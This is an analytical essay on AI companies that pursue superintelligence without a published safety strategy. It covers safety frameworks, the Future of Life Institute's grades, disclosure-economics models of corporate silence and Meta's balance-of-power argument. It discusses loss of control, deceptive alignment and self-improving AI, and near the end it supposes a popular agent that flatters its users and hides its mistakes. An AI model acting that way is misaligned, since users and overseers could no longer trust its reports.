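# AI companies pursuing superintelligence without a published safety approach

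## What counts as a published safety approach, and which companies lack one

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, but several companies say they are trying. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wants to make superintelligence available to everyone. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), a start-up that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, exists only to build it. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has also announced that it is pursuing superintelligence. Other developers, including the Chinese start-up DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI, name a nearer target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match skilled people across most kinds of mental work. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceXAI.

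Building superintelligence safely requires solving alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. The failure that worries researchers most is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. How a company releases its models also affects safety, because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them if a danger turns up later. DeepSeek, Alibaba, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the French developer Mistral all release open-weight models. Meta has too, but its Muse Wonder model of October 2026 is closed, and the company sells the best versions directly to businesses, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026).

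Critics complain that several of these companies have declared superintelligence their goal without publishing any account of how they would reach it safely. Whether that is fair depends a lot on what counts as an account.

### Five kinds of document

Companies publish, or could publish, five kinds of document that touch on safety: vision essays, safety research papers, system cards, safety frameworks and superintelligence safety strategies. These are listed from least to most informative about superintelligence.

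A vision essay is a leader's public statement of what superintelligence will bring. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg calls a balance of power the foundation of safety. Readers learn from such an essay who its author thinks should hold the technology, but not how engineers would check that it does what people ask. An author can acknowledge the danger and still omit this. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), as Asianet Newsable's *Meta AI Chief Warns Humanity About Risks of Rapid Superintelligence* reported. Wang urged the industry to leave its "default path" but did not say whether Meta is on it, as The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* pointed out.

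A safety research paper describes what researchers tried, usually on today's models, and how well it worked, but not whether the company uses the method on its own products or would hold a product back if the method failed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, counted papers from 2023 to May 2026 that were relevant to extreme risks. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The zeros come from the institute's own search, because the older list it built on did not include those companies.

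A system card comes out with a model and describes its safety tests and their results. Meta publishes the equivalent under other names. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reports that the model reached the "high risk" threshold in some domains before Meta added safeguards, that it stayed at "moderate or lower" for loss of control, and that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to that level in every domain. These documents describe how one finished model behaved under tests its developer chose. The results do not carry over to a far more capable later system, least of all one that can outthink its testers.

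A safety framework is a company policy that names dangerous capabilities, the levels that trigger action, and the safeguards the company must then have in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then, twenty companies had promised to publish a framework under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments brokered at the 2024 Seoul summit. Mistral is among those that promised a framework but have not published one. METR's list includes neither Safe Superintelligence (SSI) nor any Chinese developer.

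The twelve differ in what they commit to. METR found safeguards for released models in all of them, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The eight exclude xAI but include Google DeepMind, based on version 3.0 of its framework. Staff at the Future of Life Institute read the same version and found that it no longer contained a commitment to pause. Any count of frameworks therefore depends on how generously one reads conditional language.

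A framework describes which dangers a company watches for and what it promises to do at each level. Most of the twelve frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's survey, only Naver and xAI listed loss of control by name, while Google DeepMind listed misalignment. Meta added loss of control in April 2026. None of these four frameworks describes how the company would align a system beyond the highest level.

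In a superintelligence safety strategy, a developer would explain how it would align, control and govern a system more capable than people, including when it would stop and who would decide. Readers could not tell from the strategy alone whether the plan would work. The closest published document is probably *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research agenda for AGI that Google DeepMind's safety team published in April 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the paper covers systems at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults, concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and proposes two lines of defence against misalignment, one in the model itself and one in the security around it.

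### Who has published what

Companies' goals are harder to identify than their published documents, because many goals come from launch statements, interviews and speeches. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* opens with the company's goal. SSI gave its goal in a short launch statement in June 2024. Musk described xAI's aim in a public conversation when he launched the company in July 2023. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave his in an interview with a Chinese technology outlet in July 2024, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave his at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was turning its aim beyond AGI to superintelligence.

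Mistral is a poor fit for a list of companies pursuing superintelligence. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in April 2024 that he did not believe in AGI. The Future of Life Institute nonetheless describes all nine companies it grades as aiming at "AGI/superintelligence", a label that combines two rather different goals.

| Company | Stated goal | Documents in public |
|---|---|---|
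| Meta | "personal superintelligence to everyone" (April 2026) | Vision essays, nine safety papers, system cards, framework (April 2026) |
| xAI | AGI that seeks to understand the universe (July 2023) | Vision statements, system cards with large gaps, framework (August 2025) |
| SSI | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (June 2024) | A launch statement, closest to a vision essay |
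| DeepSeek | AGI (July 2024) | Some safety tests alongside a model; no framework |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence, with AGI as a stage on the way (September 2025) | A vision speech, four safety papers, some test results; no framework |
| Z.ai | AGI or superintelligence, on the account of the Future of Life Institute (July 2026) | Little on safety tests; no framework; says it has an internal strategy |
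| Mistral | Neither; chief executive dismissed AGI (April 2024) | Little on safety tests; no framework |
| Anthropic | A safe transition through "transformative AI" (standing mission) | Vision essays, 46 safety papers, system cards, framework (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | AGI with benefits "widely and fairly shared" (2023); superintelligence (January 2025) | Vision essays, 28 safety papers, system cards, framework (April 2025) |
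| Google DeepMind | AGI (April 2025) | 40 safety papers, system cards, framework (April 2026) |

No company in the table has the fifth document. Meta has the other four, so it has published a safety approach for the models it sells now but not for superintelligence. xAI's position is similar but weaker. SSI, whose only goal is superintelligence, has the shortest public record of the ten companies.

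### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, released the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies, all those in the table except SSI, on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff chose the companies based on a public leaderboard of model performance as of 11 April and evidence of continued investment in frontier models, and aimed to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They kept DeepSeek although it had no model in the top ten at the time. They collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the Index began.

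Seven outside reviewers then graded the evidence. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal work on machine learning and its safety. Robert Trager of Oxford studies international governance, Yi Zeng heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how to weigh the indicators within each domain. The institute put the grades on a scale from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domains.

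| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
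| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but grades for existential safety, the domain that concerns systems at or beyond human level, hardly changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave the leading three companies a D in that domain and everyone else an F. Half a year later, Anthropic and OpenAI had a D+, and every company outside the top three still had an F. Meta was among those with an F, so its better overall grade did not come from its plans for superintelligence.

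One of the four indicators in that domain, "Existential Safety Strategy", comes close to describing the missing document. Its first part is a technical plan for alignment and control. The institute wants a detailed research agenda that is "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems", proof that the company could detect a misaligned system and stop it escaping, and a protocol for serious warning signs. The second part is a plan for the transition, when AI matches or passes people in critical fields. The company should say under what conditions it would halt development or release, and how it would bring its cyber-defences up to the level of a hostile state before it builds anything critically dangerous. The third part is a plan for governance afterwards, covering how the company would run such a system or let society control it, how it would keep insiders from using it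 to seize political power, and how it would share the benefits if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

The staff also looked for a quantitative safety plan, with numerical bounds on the chance that control or alignment fails, and found none at any of the nine companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all found to have no explicit strategy for ensuring control or alignment of AGI, though all three regularly do research and planning on the question. Anthropic's partial material includes a 2023 essay that sets out three scenarios, according to how hard alignment turns out to be, and six lines of research. In its first framework, the company promised to pause if safeguards fell behind capability, but the current version commits it to delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI has published a set of principles, including defence in depth and human control,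 and a framework under which it would halt work on a model at its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's material includes its April 2025 research agenda. The institute's staff found that the language on pausing in Google DeepMind's framework changed from "would" in the first version to "may" in the second, and was gone from the third.

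They found no strategy at Meta, but they did see signs that the company had "started to engage with the topic", chiefly the new loss-of-control section in its framework. They found no strategy at xAI either, and no follow-up to some early efforts. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had nothing public. Z.ai told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy and that the field still holds many uncertainties. Withholding a strategy in this way is secrecy, which differs from the silence of a company that does not say whether it has one. Z.ai still received an F for the domain.

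No company has published the plan, including those with the best reputations for safety. The Future of Life Institute explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the others in this domain only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. These three have given a partial account, while xAI and DeepSeek have given almost none. A partial account is still useful because outsiders can identify what is missing and complain when the company weakens it. Campaigners have begun to do this. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports on the organisation's own November 2026 statement, which has more than 1,000 signatories and accuses Anthropic of racing toward superintelligence while diluting its safety commitments.

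### How far to trust the grades

No company could honestly meet the first part of the strategy indicator today. The institute's staff write in the same document that alignment and control remain unsolved, so a company with an agenda "highly likely" to solve them would be reporting a scientific breakthrough. I don't think companies have the same excuse for the other two parts. A company could decide when it would halt, or how to keep insiders from misusing the system, and write either down without discovering anything new.

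The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risk. Its home page carries the line "Fighting for a human future" and links to a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, so they don't affect the existential-safety grades, but they do reward companies for agreeing and cooperating with the grader. The expert panel leans the same way as the institute. Krueger called the companies' lack of credible plans "scandalous" in a comment printed beside the results.

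A separate index by different researchers, at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, gives some support for the low end of the ranking. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. In the 2025 round, xAI got 14 against an average of 40, and DeepSeek and Meta also did poorly among developers of open models, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Because the index covers matters such as training data, computing power and use after release, xAI's score is evidence that it discloses little in general, but only weak evidence about what it has planned.

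The scale also favors Western habits. American companies are used to governing themselves by publishing policies, and a grader who works from public documents will credit them for that. Chinese developers work under a state that sets the rules and expects compliance. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain and says that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect that environment. The summary for existential safety lists policy guidance and speeches but no binding rule, so reviewers had little to consider in place of company documents. Nationality does not fully explain the ratings, though, since the French company Mistral came last.

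Two statements in the Index don't match its tables. The key findings state that no company scored above a C- for existential safety, but no grade in the table is above a D+. The table is probably right, because the institute repeats its grades in the detailed discussion of existential safety. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the table and a C+ in the text. Its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking.

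The evidence is also ageing. The reviewers could not consider Meta's July 2026 model report, Zuckerberg's August essay or Wang's November essay. The July edition was still the latest on the institute's home page on 2 December 2026.

SSI's absence is a bigger gap. The institute mainly grades companies that have released highly capable models, and METR can only list frameworks that exist, so a developer that releases no model and no policy is missing from both. The institute also concedes that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy in the companies it grades, because they control what it sees. An F for existential safety may mean that a company has no plan or that it has one it hasn't disclosed.

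## The argument that silence means there is no adequate plan

Some critics think companies have published no plan for superintelligence because they don't have one. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about their plans to control AGI, and when it released its December 2025 grades, its head, MIT professor Max Tegmark, said that "none had a plan" (Davies, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*). He blames competition, which he thinks gives even well-meaning companies an incentive to beat their rivals to market rather than spend the time to make a product safe (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*).

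Stuart Russell, one of the Index's reviewers, wants companies to prove that they can hold the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he gives as the requirement for nuclear reactors. He wrote that companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers". Even one in ten, spread over a decade, comes to about one in a hundred a year, a million times Russell's limit. His complaint applies even to a company with an excellent secret plan, because that company hasn't shown anyone the proof.

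Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object on technical grounds. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the book's website, argues that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. Its main example is Anthropic, which has published more than most companies. The page calls Anthropic's plans "vague and poorly thought through" and complains that the company changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group Yudkowsky co-founded, takes the same view. Whether a company has published a plan hardly matters to this argument, since Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a published plan to fail too.

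Only Tegmark's remark is really an argument from silence, and it needs some qualification. The institute has asked companies in three surveys whether they have a plan for ensuring that the AGI they are trying to build "will remain controllable, safe and beneficial". The July 2025 answers are in Future of Life Institute (2025), and the later ones are in the next two editions of the Index.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
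|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes, internally | No, but working on it | Yes, internally |
| xAI | No, but working on it | No | Did not return the survey |
| OpenAI | Yes, internally, with a link to a public post | Pointed to the same post | Yes, publicly shared (same post) |
| Anthropic | Not among the respondents | Yes, publicly shared (its safety framework) | Yes, internally, with a link to a compliance framework |
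| Meta | Not among the respondents | Not among the respondents | Yes, publicly shared (its safety framework) |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral answered none of the three. When Tegmark said that no company had a plan, only xAI and Z.ai had told the institute that they lacked one, and Z.ai had added that it was working on one. OpenAI and Anthropic had pointed to documents that the institute's staff did not accept as a strategy. Tegmark's claim is therefore better read as meaning that no company has an *adequate* plan.

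### The argument in three lines

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A company with a good plan would gain by showing it.
2. These companies have shown none.
3. So they probably have none.

Few people dispute that the companies have shown no plan, since the Index found no explicit strategy at any of the nine it graded. Whether this silence means they have no good plan depends on what "good" means. If a good plan must solve alignment, almost everyone agrees that no company has one, and nobody needs to infer it from silence. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says of superintelligence that "we don't know how to do that safely", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The inference is only interesting under a weaker standard, where a good plan is one that a competent outsider would accept as a serious basis for going ahead, with its research bets,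 stopping conditions and decision-makers written down. From here on, "adequate" means good in this weaker sense.

There is some evidence that a company would gain by showing such a plan. Tegmark told Kulp that the industry had begun to take the Index more seriously. Four of the five American companies were answering its survey by December 2025, and the fifth, Meta, answered the next one. When Davies asked the companies about their grades, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sent statements describing their safety work. Companies evidently care somewhat about looking safe. Whether they care enough to publish a plan is a specific case of a question that economists have studied for decades.

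### When silence gives a company away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) explains why silence can be revealing. In its model, a salesman knows more than his buyers and may withhold what he knows. Buyers assume that anything he withholds reflects badly on the product. Sanford Grossman reached much the same result that year for sellers who know the quality of their goods.

Suppose each company knows how good its safety plan is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose also that publishing itself has no downside and that outsiders can check whatever a company publishes. If every company stays silent, outsiders rate each plan at the average, 0.5, so every company with a better plan gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the average among the silent falls to 0.25, so every company above 0.25 publishes as well. The average then drops to 0.125, and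 so on. Economists call this process unravelling. It stops only when every company but the worst has published, so a company that is still silent has in effect admitted that its plan is worthless.

If this described AI companies, the critics would be right about all the silent ones. But the result holds only if outsiders can verify quality, companies lose nothing by publishing, companies can't lie, and everyone knows that each company has something to report. As an example of lying, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, so buyers who saw its results learned nothing reliable about its cars' emissions.

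Verification is the hardest condition for a superintelligence plan to meet. Davies reports that analysts who studied the December 2025 Index found no company with a testable plan for keeping control of highly capable systems. Nobody can yet test such a plan on the system it is meant for. A company with a sound research agenda would therefore struggle to show that its plan is better than a weak but well-written one, and would gain less by publishing. Other parts of a plan are easier to check, such as whether a company has named the person who can halt a training run, and later whether that person did so.

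### What publishing costs do to the result

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly, whether the cost is money or the harm rivals and lawyers can do with the information. The same reasoning applies whatever makes a safety plan costly to publish.

Keep the scale from 0 to 1 and let publishing cost *c*, in the same units. A cost of 0.1 means that publishing takes away a tenth of what a company would gain if outsiders went from thinking its plan worthless to thinking it perfect. A company that publishes a plan of quality *q* ends up with *q* − *c*. A silent company gets the average quality of all the silent ones. If every company below some threshold *t* stays silent, that average is *t*/2. The company exactly at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and silence, so

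*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

At a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and only the worst fifth of companies stay silent. At a cost of 0.5, the threshold is 1 and all companies stay silent. The table also has a column for the critics' question, which counts a plan as adequate if it is among the best 30%.

| Cost of publishing | Who stays silent | Average quality of a silent company's plan | Chance that a silent company's plan is adequate |
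|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | Worst 20% | 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.35 | Worst 70% | 0.35 | 0% |
| 0.4 | Worst 80% | 0.4 | 12.5% |
| 0.45 | Worst 90% | 0.45 | 22% |
| 0.5 or more | Everyone | 0.5 | 30% |

In the model, a silent company certainly has no adequate plan if the cost is at most 0.35. As the cost rises from 0.35 to 0.5, silence quickly becomes weaker evidence, and from 0.5 upward an outsider learns nothing from it. Critics and defenders could therefore agree on the model and still reach opposite conclusions if they place the cost on different sides of this fairly narrow band.

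Whether companies stay silent depends on the cost of publishing relative to the reward. Suppose outsiders care only a fifth as much about plan quality, so that a plan of quality *q* earns its owner 0.2*q*. The threshold becomes 10*c*, and a cost of 0.1, which previously kept only the companies with the worst fifth of plans silent, now keeps every company silent.

Tegmark explains the missing plans by saying that competition rewards speed over safety. If he is right, a company has little reason to write a good plan, but also little reason to publish one it has written. The less the market rewards safety, the less anyone can learn from a company's silence. Tegmark's conclusion that there is no adequate plan may still be correct, but the support for it then comes from the incentives and not from the absence of documents. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that cutting corners often pays. Volkswagen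 remained a giant of its industry after the emissions scandal, as did Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

### When a company may have nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, found a different reason for silence in 1985. Outsiders may not know whether a company has any information to give, so a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

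This happens even when publishing is free. Suppose half of all companies have never assessed their plans, and outsiders rate an unassessed plan at 0.5. A company that has assessed its plan will publish only if the plan is better than the average plan among all silent companies, including those that never assessed theirs. That average is about 0.41, so roughly two-fifths of the companies that have assessed their plans will not publish them.

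Outsiders certainly can't be sure that a silent AI company has a plan to disclose. Nobody has a superintelligence on which to test a plan, and a developer can plausibly say that it is too early for one. Even so, Dye's model is a weaker defense of an AI company's silence than Verrecchia's. In Dye's model, having nothing to report doesn't reflect badly on a firm, but a company that is trying to build superintelligence and has never assessed how it would control the result has no adequate plan. Outsiders who can't tell whether a company has a bad plan or no plan may reasonably worry either way.

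Jeremy Bertomeu has since combined reporting costs and doubts about what a seller knows in one general model that gives the exact conditions under which everyone discloses. He shows that unravelling is equivalent to the collapse of a "lemons" market, where buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so offer an average price. That price drives out the owners of good cars, and the price falls again. With disclosure, good companies leave the silent group instead of the market. Anything that keeps them silent makes silence less informative.

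### How far silence should move an estimate

The disclosure models assume that companies calculate carefully and that outsiders know the companies' costs. A simpler way to judge the inference from silence is to compare how often companies with an adequate plan would stay silent with how often companies without one would. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 imaginary companies have an adequate plan, and that 95% of the other 700, or 665, publish no plan. If companies with adequate plans stay silent 40% of the time, they add another 120 silent companies. An outsider who meets a silent company should then put the chance that it has an adequate plan at 120 in 785, or about 15%, half the 30% she started with. If companies with adequate plans stay silent 90% of the time, they add 270, and the chance is 270 in 935, or about 29%, so silence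 barely changes her estimate.

The strength of this argument depends on how much more often companies without an adequate plan stay silent than companies with one. If 95% of companies without a plan and 40% of companies with one stay silent, the ratio is about 2.4, and silence is decent evidence that a company has no adequate plan. If the rates are 95% and 90%, the ratio is barely above 1, and silence is very weak evidence.

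The 95% may also be too high, because companies without an adequate plan often publish something anyway. In 2026, Meta answered the survey question by pointing to its safety framework. If only 60% of companies without an adequate plan stayed silent, the 15% would rise to 22%.

The starting estimate matters at least as much as the silence. Yudkowsky and Soares would begin near zero. Someone who starts at 1% ends below 1% at either rate, so silence makes little difference. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and worries more about centralised control of AI. A reader who agrees with him might think AI is fairly easy to control and start at 70%. Silence would then lower her estimate to about 50% or 69%, depending on the rate. She and Yudkowsky would still disagree after learning that a company had published nothing,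 because they differ on how hard the problem is.

Nobody can observe how often companies with adequate plans keep quiet, since no company is known to have one. The rate is probably closer to 90% than to 40%, because the reward for publishing looks small, as Tegmark himself implies, and outsiders can't verify the part of a plan that matters most. If so, silence alone would lower the probability that a company has an adequate plan by only a few percentage points.

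### Z.ai's unpublished strategy

Z.ai is the only company in the Index that says it has a plan but has published none of it. Its answers have changed twice in a year. In July 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, it said that it had an internal plan and preferred not to release it because its models had "not yet reached the level of AGI". By December it told the institute that it had no plan but was working on one. In July 2026 it again said it had an internal plan, which it was keeping private because the field was moving fast and many uncertainties remained.

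There are innocent explanations. Different employees may have filled in the forms with different ideas of what counts as a plan, or the company may have discarded an early draft and written another. If the last two answers are both accurate, the current strategy is less than a year old. The answer may also mean very little, because anyone can tick "Yes, internally" and the institute cannot check.

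A claim like this should still be treated as some evidence of an adequate plan. If a company with an adequate plan would claim one 90% of the time, and a company without one would do so half the time, the claim would raise an estimate of 15% to roughly a quarter, still below the 30% that the outsider began with. The December answer makes the company's later "yes" more believable, because a company that once admitted to having no plan seems willing to give an unflattering answer. But the admission also suggests that the "yes" of July 2025 was loose.

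The Future of Life Institute records that Z.ai has a team called the Safety Center, with more than ten technical staff, which works on "immediate product safety", such as preventing users from bypassing safeguards and building classifiers that detect harmful content. One would not expect this team to be carrying out a strategy for superintelligence. However, Z.ai reported training its latest model specifically to test one risk area, deceptive alignment and autonomy, before release. Deceptive alignment is the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' goals, so at least one of Z.ai's tests bears on loss of control.

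Z.ai is also open about some safety matters. Davies reports that in December 2025 it was the only company to allow uncensored publication of its external safety evaluations. A company so willing to disclose test results might be expected to publish a strategy it was proud of. But test results describe a finished model, while a strategy may describe what the company intends to build next, which could explain withholding it without necessarily justifying it. Z.ai probably has some internal document, but there is little evidence that it is adequate.

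### What would make the inference stronger

xAI's direct answers and the facts about its safety staff give outsiders better grounds for doubting it than its silence does. The company said in July 2025 that it was working on a plan and in December that it had none. In July 2025 it also reported four safety staff, three on research and model improvements and one on product safety. Four people probably could not carry out a plan for superintelligence. The institute's July 2026 edition found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

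Silence would be stronger evidence that a company has no adequate plan if it were harder to excuse. For example, companies could let an outside reviewer read their plans in confidence. The reviewer could confirm that a plan exists and say whether it is serious, without revealing its contents. A company with an adequate plan would have little reason to refuse. If such companies refused 10% of the time and those without one refused 95% of the time, a refusal would lower the estimated probability that a company has an adequate plan from 30% to about 4%.

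Under the White House Accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to have an external party assess their safety practices and to have an independent board committee receive the findings, as Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* explains. SSI and the Chinese developers did not sign. The accord is voluntary, and none of its four commitments requires a company to publish the results or to have a plan for superintelligence. If Meta or xAI asked its assessor to check whether it has such a plan and published a one-line answer, outsiders would learn more than they have from three rounds of surveys.

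## The argument that a public vision is enough: Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI could reply to critics that the most important questions to settle in advance are who will have superintelligence and what they will use it for, and that a leader can answer these publicly today. On this view, the technical dangers depend on what each new model can do, so engineers should handle them one model at a time, with tests and safeguards suited to each. A detailed safety plan for a system nobody has built would be mostly guesswork.

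Neither company has made the argument in exactly this form. Meta's version comes from two essays by Mark Zuckerberg, the company's safety framework, and the reports it publishes with its models. xAI's version starts from Elon Musk's claim that an AI with the right character would be safe.

### Superintelligence for everyone

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which Zuckerberg signed on 30 July 2025, is about 615 words long. He says that Meta's AI systems have started to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence is "now in sight". He thinks the open question is what people will direct it towards. He wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, probably through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He says that unnamed rivals would instead use superintelligence to automate all valuable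 work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output".

Two sentences of Zuckerberg's essay, 26 words in all, deal with safety. He writes that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta will need to be rigorous about mitigating them and careful about what it open-sources. He doesn't name any of the concerns or say what rigor would involve. The remark about open source is the most concrete part, since Meta was then a leading advocate of open models and was warning that it might keep some closed. The next sentence returns to empowering people. Zuckerberg opens the essay with AI self-improvement but never discusses it as a safety problem.

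Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that Meta's intentions would not determine how people used the technology. He argued that if everyone gets a superintelligence, business owners will get one too, and they "will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can" (quoted in Futurism).

Zuckerberg made a much fuller case in August 2026. He thinks most AI labs misunderstand alignment as making one superintelligence benevolent to everybody. People disagree about what is good, so any single system would have to favor some people's values over others'. He would rely instead on competing interests that check each other, as democratic institutions do. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker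 could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would find and fix the weak points.

He applies the same reasoning to AI itself. Many agents, each aligned with its own user, would check one another, and so would rival labs whose models have different values. He thinks the greatest danger is that leading labs will train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Demand would produce alignment, because people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks unless it serves their interests. If billions of people use and scrutinize such agents, he concludes, companies will have solved alignment with individuals' interests.

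This is a serious argument, and it explains why Meta might not want to publish a conventional alignment plan. A lab could align its system perfectly with its own wishes and still endanger everyone else. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for how companies would stop insiders from using AI to seize power, so the critics share part of Zuckerberg's worry.

The lawyer example works because a court hears both sides and has a judge. Equal access doesn't produce a balance where attacking is easier than defending. Zuckerberg partly concedes this for biological and chemical weapons, where he recommends "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He would have governments control physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He would also adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, though that could be too late in a pandemic.

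The step from popularity to alignment is weaker. Widespread use would show that people trust their agents, but an agent that flattered its users and hid its mistakes might be popular too. Users can also judge an agent only on the tasks they give it, so they would learn little about how a more capable system behaved inside the lab training it.

### Self-improving AI and the balance of power

Platformer was most worried by Zuckerberg's attempt in the August essay to turn AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems. That isn't entirely fair, because the essay has a section on maintaining control of superintelligence. But his answer there is again a balance of power, and he himself describes a serious threat to that balance.

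Zuckerberg sees recursive self-improvement as the threat. He argues that a lab will fall behind if it doesn't let its AI spend a lot of computing power on improving itself. But a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and then outweigh everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement and still devote "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

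The numbers don't obviously work. Suppose a self-improving AI has a share *s* of the world's computing power and gets *k* times as much intelligence from each unit as everyone else does. Its share of all the intelligence in use is then

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

With Zuckerberg's factor of 100 and a tenth of the computing power, the AI would have about 92% of the intelligence, leaving people with 8% although they directed the other 90% of the machines. With a hundredth of the computing power, the AI would still have half. If it were only twice as efficient, a tenth of the computing power would give it 18%, and the remedy would work.

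Zuckerberg's case therefore depends on how fast efficiency gains spread to the machines that work for people. He says that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, which supports his case, but also that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", which weakens it. He asks labs to observe a self-improving system's objectives carefully during those months and, at any sign of harmful behavior, to "coordinate and adjust appropriately". He doesn't specify a trigger or say who would decide. His proposal doesn't answer the worry about unconstrained self-improvement that Alexandr Wang, his chief AI officer, raised three months later.

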